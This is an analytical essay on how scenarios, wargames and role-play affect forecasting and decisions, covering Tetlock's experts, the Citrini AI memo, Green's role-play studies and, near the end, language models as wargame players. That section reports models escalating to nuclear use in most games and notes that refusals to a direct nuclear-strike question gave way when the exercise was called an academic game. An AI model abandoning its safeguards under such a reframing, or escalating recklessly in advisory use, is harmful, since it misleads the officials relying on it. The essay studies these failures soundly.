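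The Istanbul result is weaker evidence against vivid scenarios than it looks. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Some of those who judged the suspension alone may never have thought of Poland, and learning of a new route to an outcome should raise a forecaster's estimate of it. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show whether the story made one group's estimates too high or its absence made the other's too low.

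The wording of a question also affects how often people make these errors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many of them can be "made to disappear" if people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* follows the dispute in detail. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that people made the heart-attack mistake much less often when asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description. Training in statistics helped in one version of the Linda problem, where only 36% of 64 graduate students made the error. A scenario team could use the frequency wording by asking, "Out of 100 futures that start from today, how many include a suspension of relations? How many of those also include an invasion?"

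### Imagining an outcome and explaining it

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely even when the scenario has little detail. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record.

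So the effect is not automatic, and experiments with about a hundred students each are too small to show much about its size. But Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found the same pattern when they had people imagine winning a contest or being arrested. In each case, people came to believe more strongly that the event could happen to them.

Some of Carroll's students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, which made no further difference. He concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easy to picture. Derek Koehler, who reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), argued instead that when people explain or imagine a possibility, they temporarily assume it is true and see how well it fits what they know. While they do this, they frame the problem around that possibility, interpret evidence in its favour and stop looking for alternatives.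 Some of the resulting confidence remains after they drop the assumption.

If Koehler is right, any task that requires people to treat a future as true could raise their confidence in it, and most exercises in this field require that. RAND's players spend two hours deciding how to respond to a cyberattack as though it had happened. The British officials who work backwards from a future they want also assume that it arrives. Neither group is asked to believe its scenario, but Carroll did not ask participants to believe theirs either.

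### Experts whose probabilities added up to 158%

Philip Tetlock tested the effect by having political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy, the kind of exercise that scenario consultants sell. According to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, a summary of this part of Tetlock's 2005 book, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the possible Canadian futures added up to 158%.

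For example, suppose an expert thinks there is a 70% chance that Canada will stay whole and a 30% chance that it will break up. She then writes three break-up scenarios, each with its own politics and chain of events, and gives them probabilities of 25%, 20% and 15%. These add up to 60%, but she sees no reason to lower her 70% for Canada staying whole, so her total is 130%. If she scales everything down proportionally to reach 100%, the probability of a break-up becomes 60 ÷ 130, or about 46%. That is 16 points higher than her original estimate, even though she has learned nothing new about Canada.

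Tetlock's experts responded to the contradiction in different ways. LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, that "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big theory, tended to return to their original numbers when they learned of the error. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and are usually the better forecasters, moved towards the numbers they had produced during the exercise. The inflation was greater for foxes than for hedgehogs, for specialists than for other well-informed people, and for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same. It also grew with the amount of detail.

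Canada held together, so the exercise had led people to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte calls the evidence for reduced accuracy limited, which is fair, because two topics are too few to show how scenarios affect accuracy in general. The evidence that scenarios distort probabilities is stronger, because the probabilities totaled 158% when they should have totaled 100%, regardless of what happens to Canada.

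The experts would have left with distorted beliefs even if nobody had asked them for probabilities. A planner in the Shell tradition would reply that nobody should have asked, but then the distortion would have gone unnoticed.

The better defence of AI scenarios is that the bias may have pushed people in the right direction. Tetlock's experts expected too much political change before they did any exercise, so imagining more of it made their forecasts worse. AI experts, by contrast, have mostly expected too little progress in recent years. Somebody who read *AI 2027* in 2025 and became irrationally confident in fast progress would probably have made better forecasts for 2026. That improvement would have been luck, because an equally vivid story about AI stalling would have pushed the same reader the other way.

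### Whether a second story helps

Scenario planners already recommend the obvious remedy, which is to write more than one story. *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation* (Litchfield and Fan, 2007) reviews the evidence for it. The psychologist Craig Anderson ran the clearest early test in 1982. His participants looked at data on whether people who take risks make better firefighters, and explained why the answer might be yes or no. Then they learned that the data were fictional. People who had written one explanation still believed in a stronger relationship than people who had written none.

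Other participants explained one relationship and then the opposite one. This significantly reduced the bias, although they still leaned towards whichever explanation they had written first. Describing both possibilities before seeing any data worked equally well. Later experiments on predicting sports results, by Edward Hirt and Keith Markman, suggested that any plausible alternative, not only the opposite, can be enough to make people consider more possibilities.

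This supports using sets of scenarios rather than single ones. It is compatible with Tetlock's result, although the two seem to conflict because his experts also considered several futures. In Anderson's experiment, the stories competed over one question, so belief in one reduced belief in the other. Tetlock's experts explored many branches of the same change, and came to see each branch as more likely without seeing the others as much less likely. A set of five AI futures could have either effect. If four involve upheaval, readers may end up thinking upheaval is more likely than they did before, even though the set looks balanced.

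The two endings of *AI 2027* differ on whether humanity survives, but in both, AI takes over AI research within a couple of years. Judging by Anderson's evidence, readers who wanted to correct for the effect on their timelines would need to read a different story, ideally an equally detailed one, in which automation takes much longer.

Writing more stories also has a drawback. In two experiments, Litchfield and Fan gave people a case about employee theft at a fast-food chain and asked them for one explanation or several. Writing several made people more willing to delay action while they looked for information, as planners hope. But it could also make them feel they already had enough good explanations and did not need more data.

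Tetlock's team later gave "scenario training" to some participants in the forecasting tournament it won. The training taught them to imagine new futures and consider more possibilities, but also not to overpredict change or let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. An organiser of an AI workshop could check for the second error in five minutes by collecting everyone's probabilities before and after the workshop and adding up each person's total.

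### What AI warnings do to readers

The closest evidence on AI comes from experiments with short texts. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published three preregistered survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines describing AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

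Hoes and Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. They found no sign of this. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophic risks, but people stayed just as worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with.

As in the older experiments, reading about a future raised concern about it. The result also suggests that people can worry more about one future without worrying less about another, which is reminiscent of the 158%. But a person can reasonably become more concerned about a 1% risk after reading what it would involve, while still thinking its probability is 1%. Headlines are also very different from a story that takes an hour to read and proceeds month by month. A proper test would give each person either the whole of *AI 2027*, an equally long story about a plateau,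 or a plain summary of the same arguments, and ask for probabilities a few weeks later.

### The Citrini memo

On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a story about AI that became an accidental test of this kind, with money at stake. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) takes the form of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. James van Geelen had founded the firm in 2023, and its newsletter had become the most popular finance newsletter on Substack after some early, successful bets on AI and weight-loss drugs. He wrote the memo with Alap Shah, who had suggested asking whether AI could succeed so well that it hurt the economy.

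The preface describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction", meant to model a possibility that few people had explored. The memo then opens with an unemployment rate of 10.2% and a stock market down 38% from its October 2026 peak.

The memo describes a feedback loop. AI improves, so companies need fewer office workers and lay some off. Those workers spend less, which hurts the companies that sell to them. These companies protect their profits by replacing more of their own staff with AI, and their spending on it helps AI improve further. In an ordinary recession, falling demand would make companies cut investment, including in AI. The memo argues that companies would keep spending on AI in this case because it replaces staff who cost more. Its example is a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. The company's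 AI budget has quadrupled, while its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

The workers who lose their jobs are well paid, so the damage spreads widely through the economy. In the memo, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, and a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. AI agents that shop on people's behalf find the cheapest delivery service and avoid card fees, which ruins companies that depended on customers' habits. Software firms can't repay loans from private lenders, and some of that lending was funded by the savings of people who bought annuities from life insurers. By June 2028, investors are asking whether even the safest borrowers in a $13 trillion mortgage market will be able to pay.

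The memo is better suited than most scenarios to produce the effects that psychologists measured. Each event causes the next, and the companies are real. Invented Bloomberg headlines give precise figures, such as a 14% growth rate at the software company ServiceNow. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. The memo doesn't give a probability for any of these events.

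### What moved the market on 23 February

The next day the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Dow Jones 1.7% and the Nasdaq 1.1%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

The word "partly" matters because much else had happened. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) puts tariffs first and fears about AI second. CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) explains that President Trump had announced temporary tariffs of 10% the previous Friday, after a Supreme Court ruling, and raised them to 15% on the Saturday. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) adds rising tension between the United States and Iran.

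For weeks, investors had also been selling shares in companies that AI might hurt. On 12 February, ten days before the memo, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% for that reason, according to Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*. That fall was bigger than the one after the memo and had the same explanation, but it happened without the memo.

Falls in individual companies' share prices are more informative than the fall in the index, because the memo made specific claims about some of those companies. The Edge Singapore linked the memo to the falls in technology, delivery and payment shares. In its *Stock Market Update*, the investment site Briefing.com gave reasons for several of the other falls.

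| Company | Fall on 23 February | Part in the memo | Other reasons for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | Not one of its main examples | Anthropic said its AI could modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM machines |
| KKR (private equity) | 8.9% | Suffers when software loans default | A rival lender, Blue Owl, had restricted withdrawals the week before |
| American Express | 7.2% | Loses both well-paid customers and card fees | General market fall |
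| DoorDash (food delivery) | More than 6.5% | Loses its customers to cheaper apps | General market fall |

IBM's stock had its worst day since October 2000, but the memo had little to do with it. The strongest evidence for the memo's influence is American Express, which fell seven times as much as the average large company. Tariffs don't obviously explain that difference. Briefing.com attributed the falls in payment companies to a fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners. That worry is unusual, and it is one of the memo's central claims. DoorDash is a similar case, since the memo calls it the "poster child" for companies that depend on customers' habits.

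The timing of the fall doesn't favour either explanation. The S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose before it fell, as Sosnick (2026) noted that day in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*. By the time it opened, investors had known about the tariffs since Saturday and could have read the memo on Sunday. Sosnick wrote only that the memo was "said to be" the immediate cause.

The memo was therefore probably the main reason payment and delivery shares fell so far, and one of several reasons for the falls in software and private equity. Nobody can precisely separate its effect on the whole market from that of the tariffs, but it was probably small, since a 1% fall was not unusual that month.

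In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman likens the market's reaction to that of listeners to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play, which presented a Martian invasion as a news broadcast. Krugman says the play made thousands of Americans panic, but historians such as Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic. His comparison therefore also shows, perhaps unintentionally, how easy it is to overstate a famous story's effect on its audience. Unlike some of Welles's listeners, who thought the invasion was real, investors knew the scenario was set in the future, in 2028.

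Investors didn't have to believe the memo to sell, either. In its scenario, the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000 and then loses 38%, which would leave it at about 4,960, or 28% below its close on the Friday before the memo. If investors had been ignoring this future and now gave it a 3% to 4% chance, with nothing else changed, the index should fall by about 1%. Some traders may have sold only because they expected others to. Prices can't show whether the memo taught investors about a risk they had overlooked or merely made an unlikely future easy to picture. With American Express, it may well have done both.

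### Citadel Securities' rebuttal

Two days after the memo came out, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It copies the memo's format but begins with actual figures, including an unemployment rate of 4.28%. Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and surveys showed that daily use of AI at work was fairly stable. Flight mocked the idea that someone could predict the future of employment in a Substack post when economists struggle to forecast it two months ahead.

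He made three main arguments. First, new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and an AI's ability to improve itself doesn't make companies adopt it faster. Second, replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power, and its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. Third, if companies produce more, somebody must be buying it, so output can't surge while total demand collapses. The owners of AI companies would spend or invest at least some of their profits, and democratic governments would step in if they didn't.

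Flight puts the most weight on his argument about demand, but part of it doesn't apply to the memo. In the memo, output booms in 2026, while companies are spending enormous sums on data centres, so there is a buyer. By the middle of 2027 the economy is in recession and output is falling, which is consistent with the rules of accounting. Flight's stronger argument is that the memo requires several things at once: rapid adoption, near-total replacement of workers, little new investment elsewhere, no government response and no shortage of computing power. This is in effect an argument that the story has many steps, though Flight, like the memo, doesn't put a probability on any of them.

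His figures for February 2026 were useful for calming investors but couldn't test a story whose worst events come in 2027 and 2028. News coverage added to the confusion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, calls the memo "financial fiction" and then reports that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath" in private lending. The memo's preface had said it was not a prediction, but this had as little effect as telling Anderson's participants that the firefighters were invented.

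Lichtenberg also reports some support for the memo. Robert Allen, an economic historian, calls the decades of Britain's industrial revolution when output per person grew but wages did not "Engels' pause". He told the *Financial Times* that a similar pause began in America and Britain in the early 1970s. Analysts at Bank of America had also noticed profits gaining on wages. That trend has continued. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) put employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year was on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929.

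However, the share of income that goes to workers can fall without mass unemployment, and mass unemployment has not happened. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) gave an unemployment rate of 4.0% for November, lower than when the memo appeared, although hiring had stalled. This doesn't refute the memo, in which unemployment had not yet jumped by the end of 2026. But to reach 10.2% by June 2028, the rate would have to rise by more than six points in 19 months. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, it took 22 months to rise by five points.

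### Event 201

Citrini's readers treated a scenario as a forecast. People made the same mistake about Event 201, but after the fact. Event 201 was a tabletop exercise that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health had to respond to a fictional new coronavirus that spread from pigs to people in Brazil and killed 65 million people within 18 months.

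About ten weeks later, China reported the first cases of what became Covid-19. People began asking whether the exercise had predicted the outbreak, and conspiracy theorists claimed that the organisers had planned the outbreak. On 24 January 2020 the Center published a correction, which said that it had not made a prediction and had stated this at the time. The Center added that it was not now forecasting 65 million deaths, and that the figures it had used to model the imaginary virus did not resemble those of the real one.

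The coincidence is smaller than it looks, because coronaviruses had already caused the SARS outbreak of 2003 and the MERS outbreak of 2012 and were a sensible choice for an exercise. The same Center had run earlier exercises with other diseases, including an invented virus in 2018, and nobody remembers those as failed predictions. With enough exercises, one is likely to resemble the next pandemic in some respect. This one was wrong in other respects. The real virus did not come from Brazilian pigs, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021.

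The correction was accurate but omitted that the organisers did have a view about the future. Their publicity for the exercise said that experts thought a global epidemic was "only a matter of time", which was a vague forecast but a correct one. The pigs, the country and the death toll were details that gave the players something to work with. If the organisers had published a probability for a severe pandemic in the next ten years, and a separate probability that it would be a coronavirus, the public could have seen which part of the exercise the organisers believed. Citrini could have done the same for 10% unemployment by 2028, which would have given investors who read the memo that Sunday a specific probability to dispute.

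## Whether games predict what people will do

The best evidence that games can predict decisions comes from experiments in which people, mostly students, acted out real disputes without knowing the outcomes. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher in New Zealand, ran some of these experiments, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School ran most of the others. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* cited such experiments to support their own game.

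### Six disputes with known endings

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three forecasting methods on six conflicts. In one conflict, nurses went on strike because management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive-care nurses and junior doctors. In the role-play of this dispute, two players represented management, two represented the union, and one was a mediator. Each read a description of their own role and then one of the dispute. They could improvise as long as they stayed in character, but had to accept the mediator's help if they had no deal after 30 minutes. At the end, they picked the decision they had reached from a short list.

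Other people read the same material and picked the decision they thought most likely, as did 21 game theorists. The table shows how often each method's predictions matched the actual decision. "Chance" is the score for choosing from the list at random.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists want financial support from a government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
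| A manufacturer proposes a commercial partnership | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| British Steel's managers consider buying new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's interests clash with its customers' | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

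The role-play column covers 158 games with 933 players. On average, unaided judges did no better than chance, and in the first two conflicts they did much worse, so most of them must have firmly expected a different outcome. In the partnership case, the two companies made a long-term commitment, as did three-quarters of the role-playing groups, but most of the game theorists had predicted a short trial.

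Armstrong argues that a method predicts better the more realistically it represents the conflict. Someone thinking alone has to guess how each side will respond to the other, while role-players respond to real offers and refusals. This fits Schelling's impossibility theorem. The role-players also took longer than most of the judges, but time alone probably doesn't explain their success. Game theorists who spent more than 40 minutes on a forecast were right 40% of the time, compared with 36% for those who spent 25 minutes or less.

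Green also describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors before a new market opened in 1999. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the executives ignored the results. A manager later told Green that the exercise had predicted what happened, as the company found out "to our cost".

### Objections to the experiments

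Reviewers complained that the samples were small, and six conflicts are few no matter how many people play them. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, replied with a test that treats each conflict as one observation. Role-play beat the game theorists in five conflicts and lost in one, by the smallest margin of the six. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least as favorable to role-play, taking margins into account, would occur in 2 of the 64 possible patterns of wins and losses, or about 3% of the time.

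Role-play lost only in the drug company case, where nobody played the customers and there was nobody to negotiate with. Armstrong left this case out of a second comparison because he had already argued that role-play suits conflicts between parties who interact. Without it, role-play was right 61% of the time and the game theorists 28%, about the same as chance. Green (2004) later extended the work to eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research, in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*. Role-play was still well ahead at 62%, but the game theorists, at 31%, no longer did better than unaided students, at 32%.

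A list of possible outcomes makes prediction easier because its writer makes sure to include the right answer. Green gave every method the same list, so this can't explain why role-play did better, but it does mean that nobody should expect 64% accuracy on an open question. He also tried a score that gave credit for near misses, and role-play earned 10.5 points out of 12, while the game theorists earned 2.

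Another objection is that the role-players were students. Armstrong answers that some of them may not have taken the exercise seriously, which would make role-play look worse than it is. Green ran two of the nurses' games with ten people chosen for relevant experience, such as union negotiators and professional mediators. Neither group reached a deal in an hour and a half, but both named the real settlement when he asked what would have happened if they had continued. Two games are too few to show whether experience matters. Students also probably understand a pay dispute better than they would a nuclear crisis.

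Armstrong and his colleagues collected 119 of the 158 role-plays, so he isn't an independent judge of the results. He recommended that someone who believed in game theory repeat the experiments. Simpler methods may also recover some of role-play's advantage. Forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones later scored 45%, well above unaided judgement but below role-play.

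### What AI games lack

Green could score 64% of the games as right because he knew how each dispute had ended. Nobody can yet score a game about superintelligence in 2028 that way. His players also took on existing jobs, in disputes that a neutral observer had described from the record. A player acting as president during an intelligence explosion must invent much of the job, and there is no list of options that includes the right answer.

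Green's games also needed no referee, because the players' agreement was the outcome. In *Intelligence Rising*, by contrast, the facilitator decides whether a company's secret research succeeds, even if two governments have agreed to ban the technology. Green's experiments therefore give some support to the parts of an AI game in which a few parties bargain over something they control, such as whether two companies will adopt a common safety standard, but none to the parts that depend on how the technology behaves.

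Organisers could test AI games on disguised past decisions, as Green did. One candidate is the dispute at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. Role-play seems to predict this sort of conflict well, but most people who would volunteer for such a game would recognise the case. One of Green's recruits recognised British Steel, but luckily did not remember what the company had decided.

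### The games before Midway

Referees can also change a game's result after the players have made their decisions. In the most famous example, from May 1942, Japanese naval officers aboard the battleship *Yamato* played through their coming attack on Midway, an American-held island in the Pacific. During the game, American bombers from the island attacked the Japanese aircraft carriers, and an umpire, Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice and ruled that nine bombs had hit, sinking two carriers. Admiral Matome Ugaki, who was running the game, reduced the hits to three and the sunken carriers to one. The carrier that was still counted as sunk then reappeared in the next game, about operations after Midway. A month later, Japan lost both carriers and two others in the real battle.

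Even if the story is accurate, the dice did not predict the battle, although popular accounts present them as a correct forecast that an arrogant admiral suppressed. The dice were supposed to settle how many hits bombers based on Midway would score on the Japanese carriers. Those bombers scored none, so Ugaki's three hits were closer to the truth than Okumiya's nine. Dive bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage. The story comes from a book by Okumiya and the pilot Mitsuo Fuchida, and the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully have shown that Fuchida's account of the battle is unreliable on important points.

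The games did raise a good question about what the Japanese fleet would do if American carriers appeared while its planes were away bombing Midway. The carrier staff had no clear answer. Admiral Yamamoto, the commander-in-chief, wanted half the planes kept ready to attack ships. On the morning of the battle, Admiral Nagumo, who commanded the carriers, ordered those planes rearmed for a second strike on Midway, and soon learned that American ships were nearby. Peter Perla, in his history of wargaming, puts more blame on the officers who ignored the warning than on the game.

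### Millennium Challenge 2002

The American military's Millennium Challenge 2002 exercise cost about $250 million and combined computer simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, an unnamed country in the Persian Gulf. He expected the Americans to attack, so he struck first with missiles and swarms of small boats. In the simulation he sank more than a dozen ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers then restored the sunken ships and continued the exercise.

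There was a good reason to refloat the ships, although many retellings treat that decision as the scandal. Thousands of troops had come to train, and General Peter Pace, then the second most senior American officer, asked what they would have gained from sitting idle for the remaining 13 days. Defenders of the exercise have also argued that the simulation put the ships unrealistically close to shore and mishandled their defences. If so, the sinking is poor evidence of what would happen in a real war.

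According to Micah Zenko, who has written a history of the exercise, the organisers then interfered more seriously. They made Van Riper's side expose its air defences so that American forces could destroy them, and stopped it from shooting at aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up his command partway through. He worried that the military would present its new ideas about warfare as tested when they had not been. The official report later admitted that the organisers had constrained his side "to the point where the end state was scripted".

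Ugaki and the American organisers had reasonable grounds for reviving sunk ships, because officers can't practise the next phase of an operation with a fleet they have lost. But the result of a game after ships are revived is not evidence that the plan works. One safeguard would be to publish every ruling that an organiser overturned, with the reason for the change. This would be just as useful in games about AI, where organisers often want players to reach a particular crisis before the session ends.

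### Language models as players

Games with human players are expensive, so designers rarely run one more than a few dozen times. A language model can play the same game hundreds of times, and researchers increasingly use models as substitute players.

The early results are now mainly of historical interest, because companies have replaced the models tested. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reports a simulation with five models. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each run had eight AI "nations" that chose from 27 actions over 14 days. It says all the models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. Also in 2024, 107 national-security experts and a set of models separately played a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on the broad approach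 but differed on many particular actions.

For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play each other. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six nuclear crises against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from options ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war, and they could say one thing and do another.

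At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) summarises two other findings: threats were more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield, and models under pressure sometimes reduced their violence but never made concessions. By contrast, the organisers of Schelling's games in the 1960s could hardly get American officials to the brink of nuclear war. But the games also differed, so the contrast doesn't establish that models are more reckless than people.

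*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that the models learned this behaviour from their training data, which contains far more writing about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. An experiment in September, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), pointed to another cause. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

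They ran each version only a few times. Three peaceful games in a row are enough to show that Payne's figure doesn't carry over to their game, since a true rate of nuclear use of 95% would produce that result about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³). But they ran too few games to measure how much the objective matters, because a model that escalates in half of all games would still produce three peaceful ones in a row 12.5% of the time.

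League and Dawson point out that their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, since it gave the models no goals and no menu, and that they don't know which difference mattered. Their third version suggests that a model doesn't need a menu to use nuclear weapons. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to run the game many times with both a goal and a menu, with only a goal, with only a menu, and with neither. Testing Panda and Reddie's idea would also take models with different training data.

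Smaller changes can also alter a model's decisions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites earlier work in which models decided differently when a crisis was reworded or simply run again. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models an identical history of a conflict over an invented resource, "oranium", and changed only the language. The rest of its title suggests asking in Japanese. Several of the models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine chose a move when the researchers described the exercise as an academic game. A government testing how a model would advise it in a crisis could therefore get different answers depending on how it asked.

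Other designers have put people and models in the same game. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played five turns against a Russia run by ChatGPT 4.0. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, with a naval escort, anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Such an opponent can surprise the players and make them defend their assumptions, which is most of what Schelling wanted from a game, but it doesn't show whether Moscow would act the same way. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that a model would capture how strange real people are, even if it mirrored human decisions in a game.

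### Five ways these games can fail

In an open-ended game, a model can both play a country and decide what happens to that country. Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argue that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. They name five failure modes, and the examples below are illustrations, except for the figures on planning.

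**Decision laundering** means presenting a choice somebody has already made as if it were the result of a game. Suppose an official who favours a blockade tells the model that the enemy usually gives in to pressure. The official runs 500 games and reports to the minister that the blockade worked in 80% of them, without mentioning the instruction.

**Adjudication opacity** means nobody can tell why the referee ruled as it did. Ugaki's officers could see the dice and argue about the number of hits. If a model rules that a blockade has failed, it will write a fluent explanation, but that explanation may have little to do with what produced the ruling. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes using wargame referees' traditional practices to improve how AI systems judge and grade.

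**Role collapse** happens when a model stops playing distinct characters. NSI instructed ChatGPT to consider the influence of different Russian institutions and then give one unified response. If the model's generals and diplomats all reason like the same helpful assistant, the game leaves out the internal disputes that often determine what a government does.

In **escalation-through-adjudication**, the referee makes a crisis worse than any player intended. For example, a player orders a warning shot, the model acting as referee writes that the shell hit a patrol boat and killed twelve sailors, and the other side retaliates. A researcher who counts only the final outcome would attribute the escalation to the players rather than the referee.

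The last is a **failure of strategic imagination**, in which models overlook possibilities that a good planner would see. *MA-Bench* (2026), which tested sixteen models on military planning, provides some evidence of this. The models missed 42% of the required points that the briefing stated outright and 67% of those they had to infer. Most failures were omissions, and fewer than 1% were errors of fact or reasoning. This is a serious weakness in a method whose main attraction is that an opponent will think of what the analyst didn't. Running the same model a thousand times may not help, because Schelling's theorem, that no one can list the things that would never occur to them, also applies to models.

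Matlin and Riedl still see these games as useful for stress-testing AI systems that might one day advise decision-makers. Because these tests study the AI player itself, it doesn't need to resemble a human leader. The testers would still have to use the same model version and the same kind of instructions as the government would.

### What a frequency in a game means

Payne's 95% is 20 of 21 games. If those games were independent, the true rate for that set of models, crises and rules would probably lie between 76% and nearly 100%. Running 10,000 games would shrink the margin of error from chance to less than half a percentage point, but the result would still depend on the design of Payne's game. League and Dawson changed the set-up and got a very different result.

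Estimating the probability of nuclear war also requires knowing how likely the crisis is. If a crisis like Payne's had a 1% chance of occurring in the next ten years, and leaders used nuclear weapons in 95% of such crises, the chance of nuclear use by this route would be 0.95%. The game doesn't measure how likely the crisis is or how often real leaders would use nuclear weapons in it. Repeated runs are more useful for comparisons within the game, such as whether nuclear use becomes more common when Red is given an objective and nothing else changes.

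The frequency of an outcome across games can become a useful forecast if someone checks it against reality. Armstrong describes a negotiation over royalties between the International Institute of Forecasters and its publisher. Unaided judges gave a 12% chance that the contract would end, while it ended in 42% of role-plays. The contract did end, so the role-play figure gets a Brier score of 0.34 and the judges' figure gets 0.77 (lower is better), though one case proves little.

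Green's results add six more conflicts. In five of them, a majority of the groups reached the same decision, and it matched the actual decision each time, although the average majority was only 70%. So if 70% of groups agree on the outcome of a pay dispute, a forecaster has some reason to put the probability of that outcome at 70% or higher. Designers of AI games have no such record. They could start one by running games about decisions only months away, such as a legislature's vote on an AI bill, and publishing, before the vote, how often each result came up.

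## Whether exercises lead to better decisions

Most organisers run an exercise to help participants make better decisions afterwards, and rarely to get a forecast. An exercise could improve decisions even if it predicted badly. Such improvement is hard to check, because a sensible decision can turn out badly and nobody sees what the same people would have decided without the exercise. Most researchers have therefore measured something easier, such as whether participants change their minds, how confident they are, or how good they think their decisions were.

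### Experiments with students and experts

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports one of the few experiments, with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to decide differently depending on how the same facts are described. For example, a manager might approve a project with a 60% chance of success but reject it when told of a 40% chance of failure. Scenario planning also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional strategy tools did.

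However, *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. The framing result is more convincing, since students can't produce it just by liking the method. But it concerns only one kind of error, and a decision without that error can still be poor.

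Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, all with students. Two of them produced conflicting results on confidence. In one, MBA students gave wider ranges for figures such as market share after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. In the other, psychology students became more confident than a control group in their forecasts of things like the world's population fifty years ahead.

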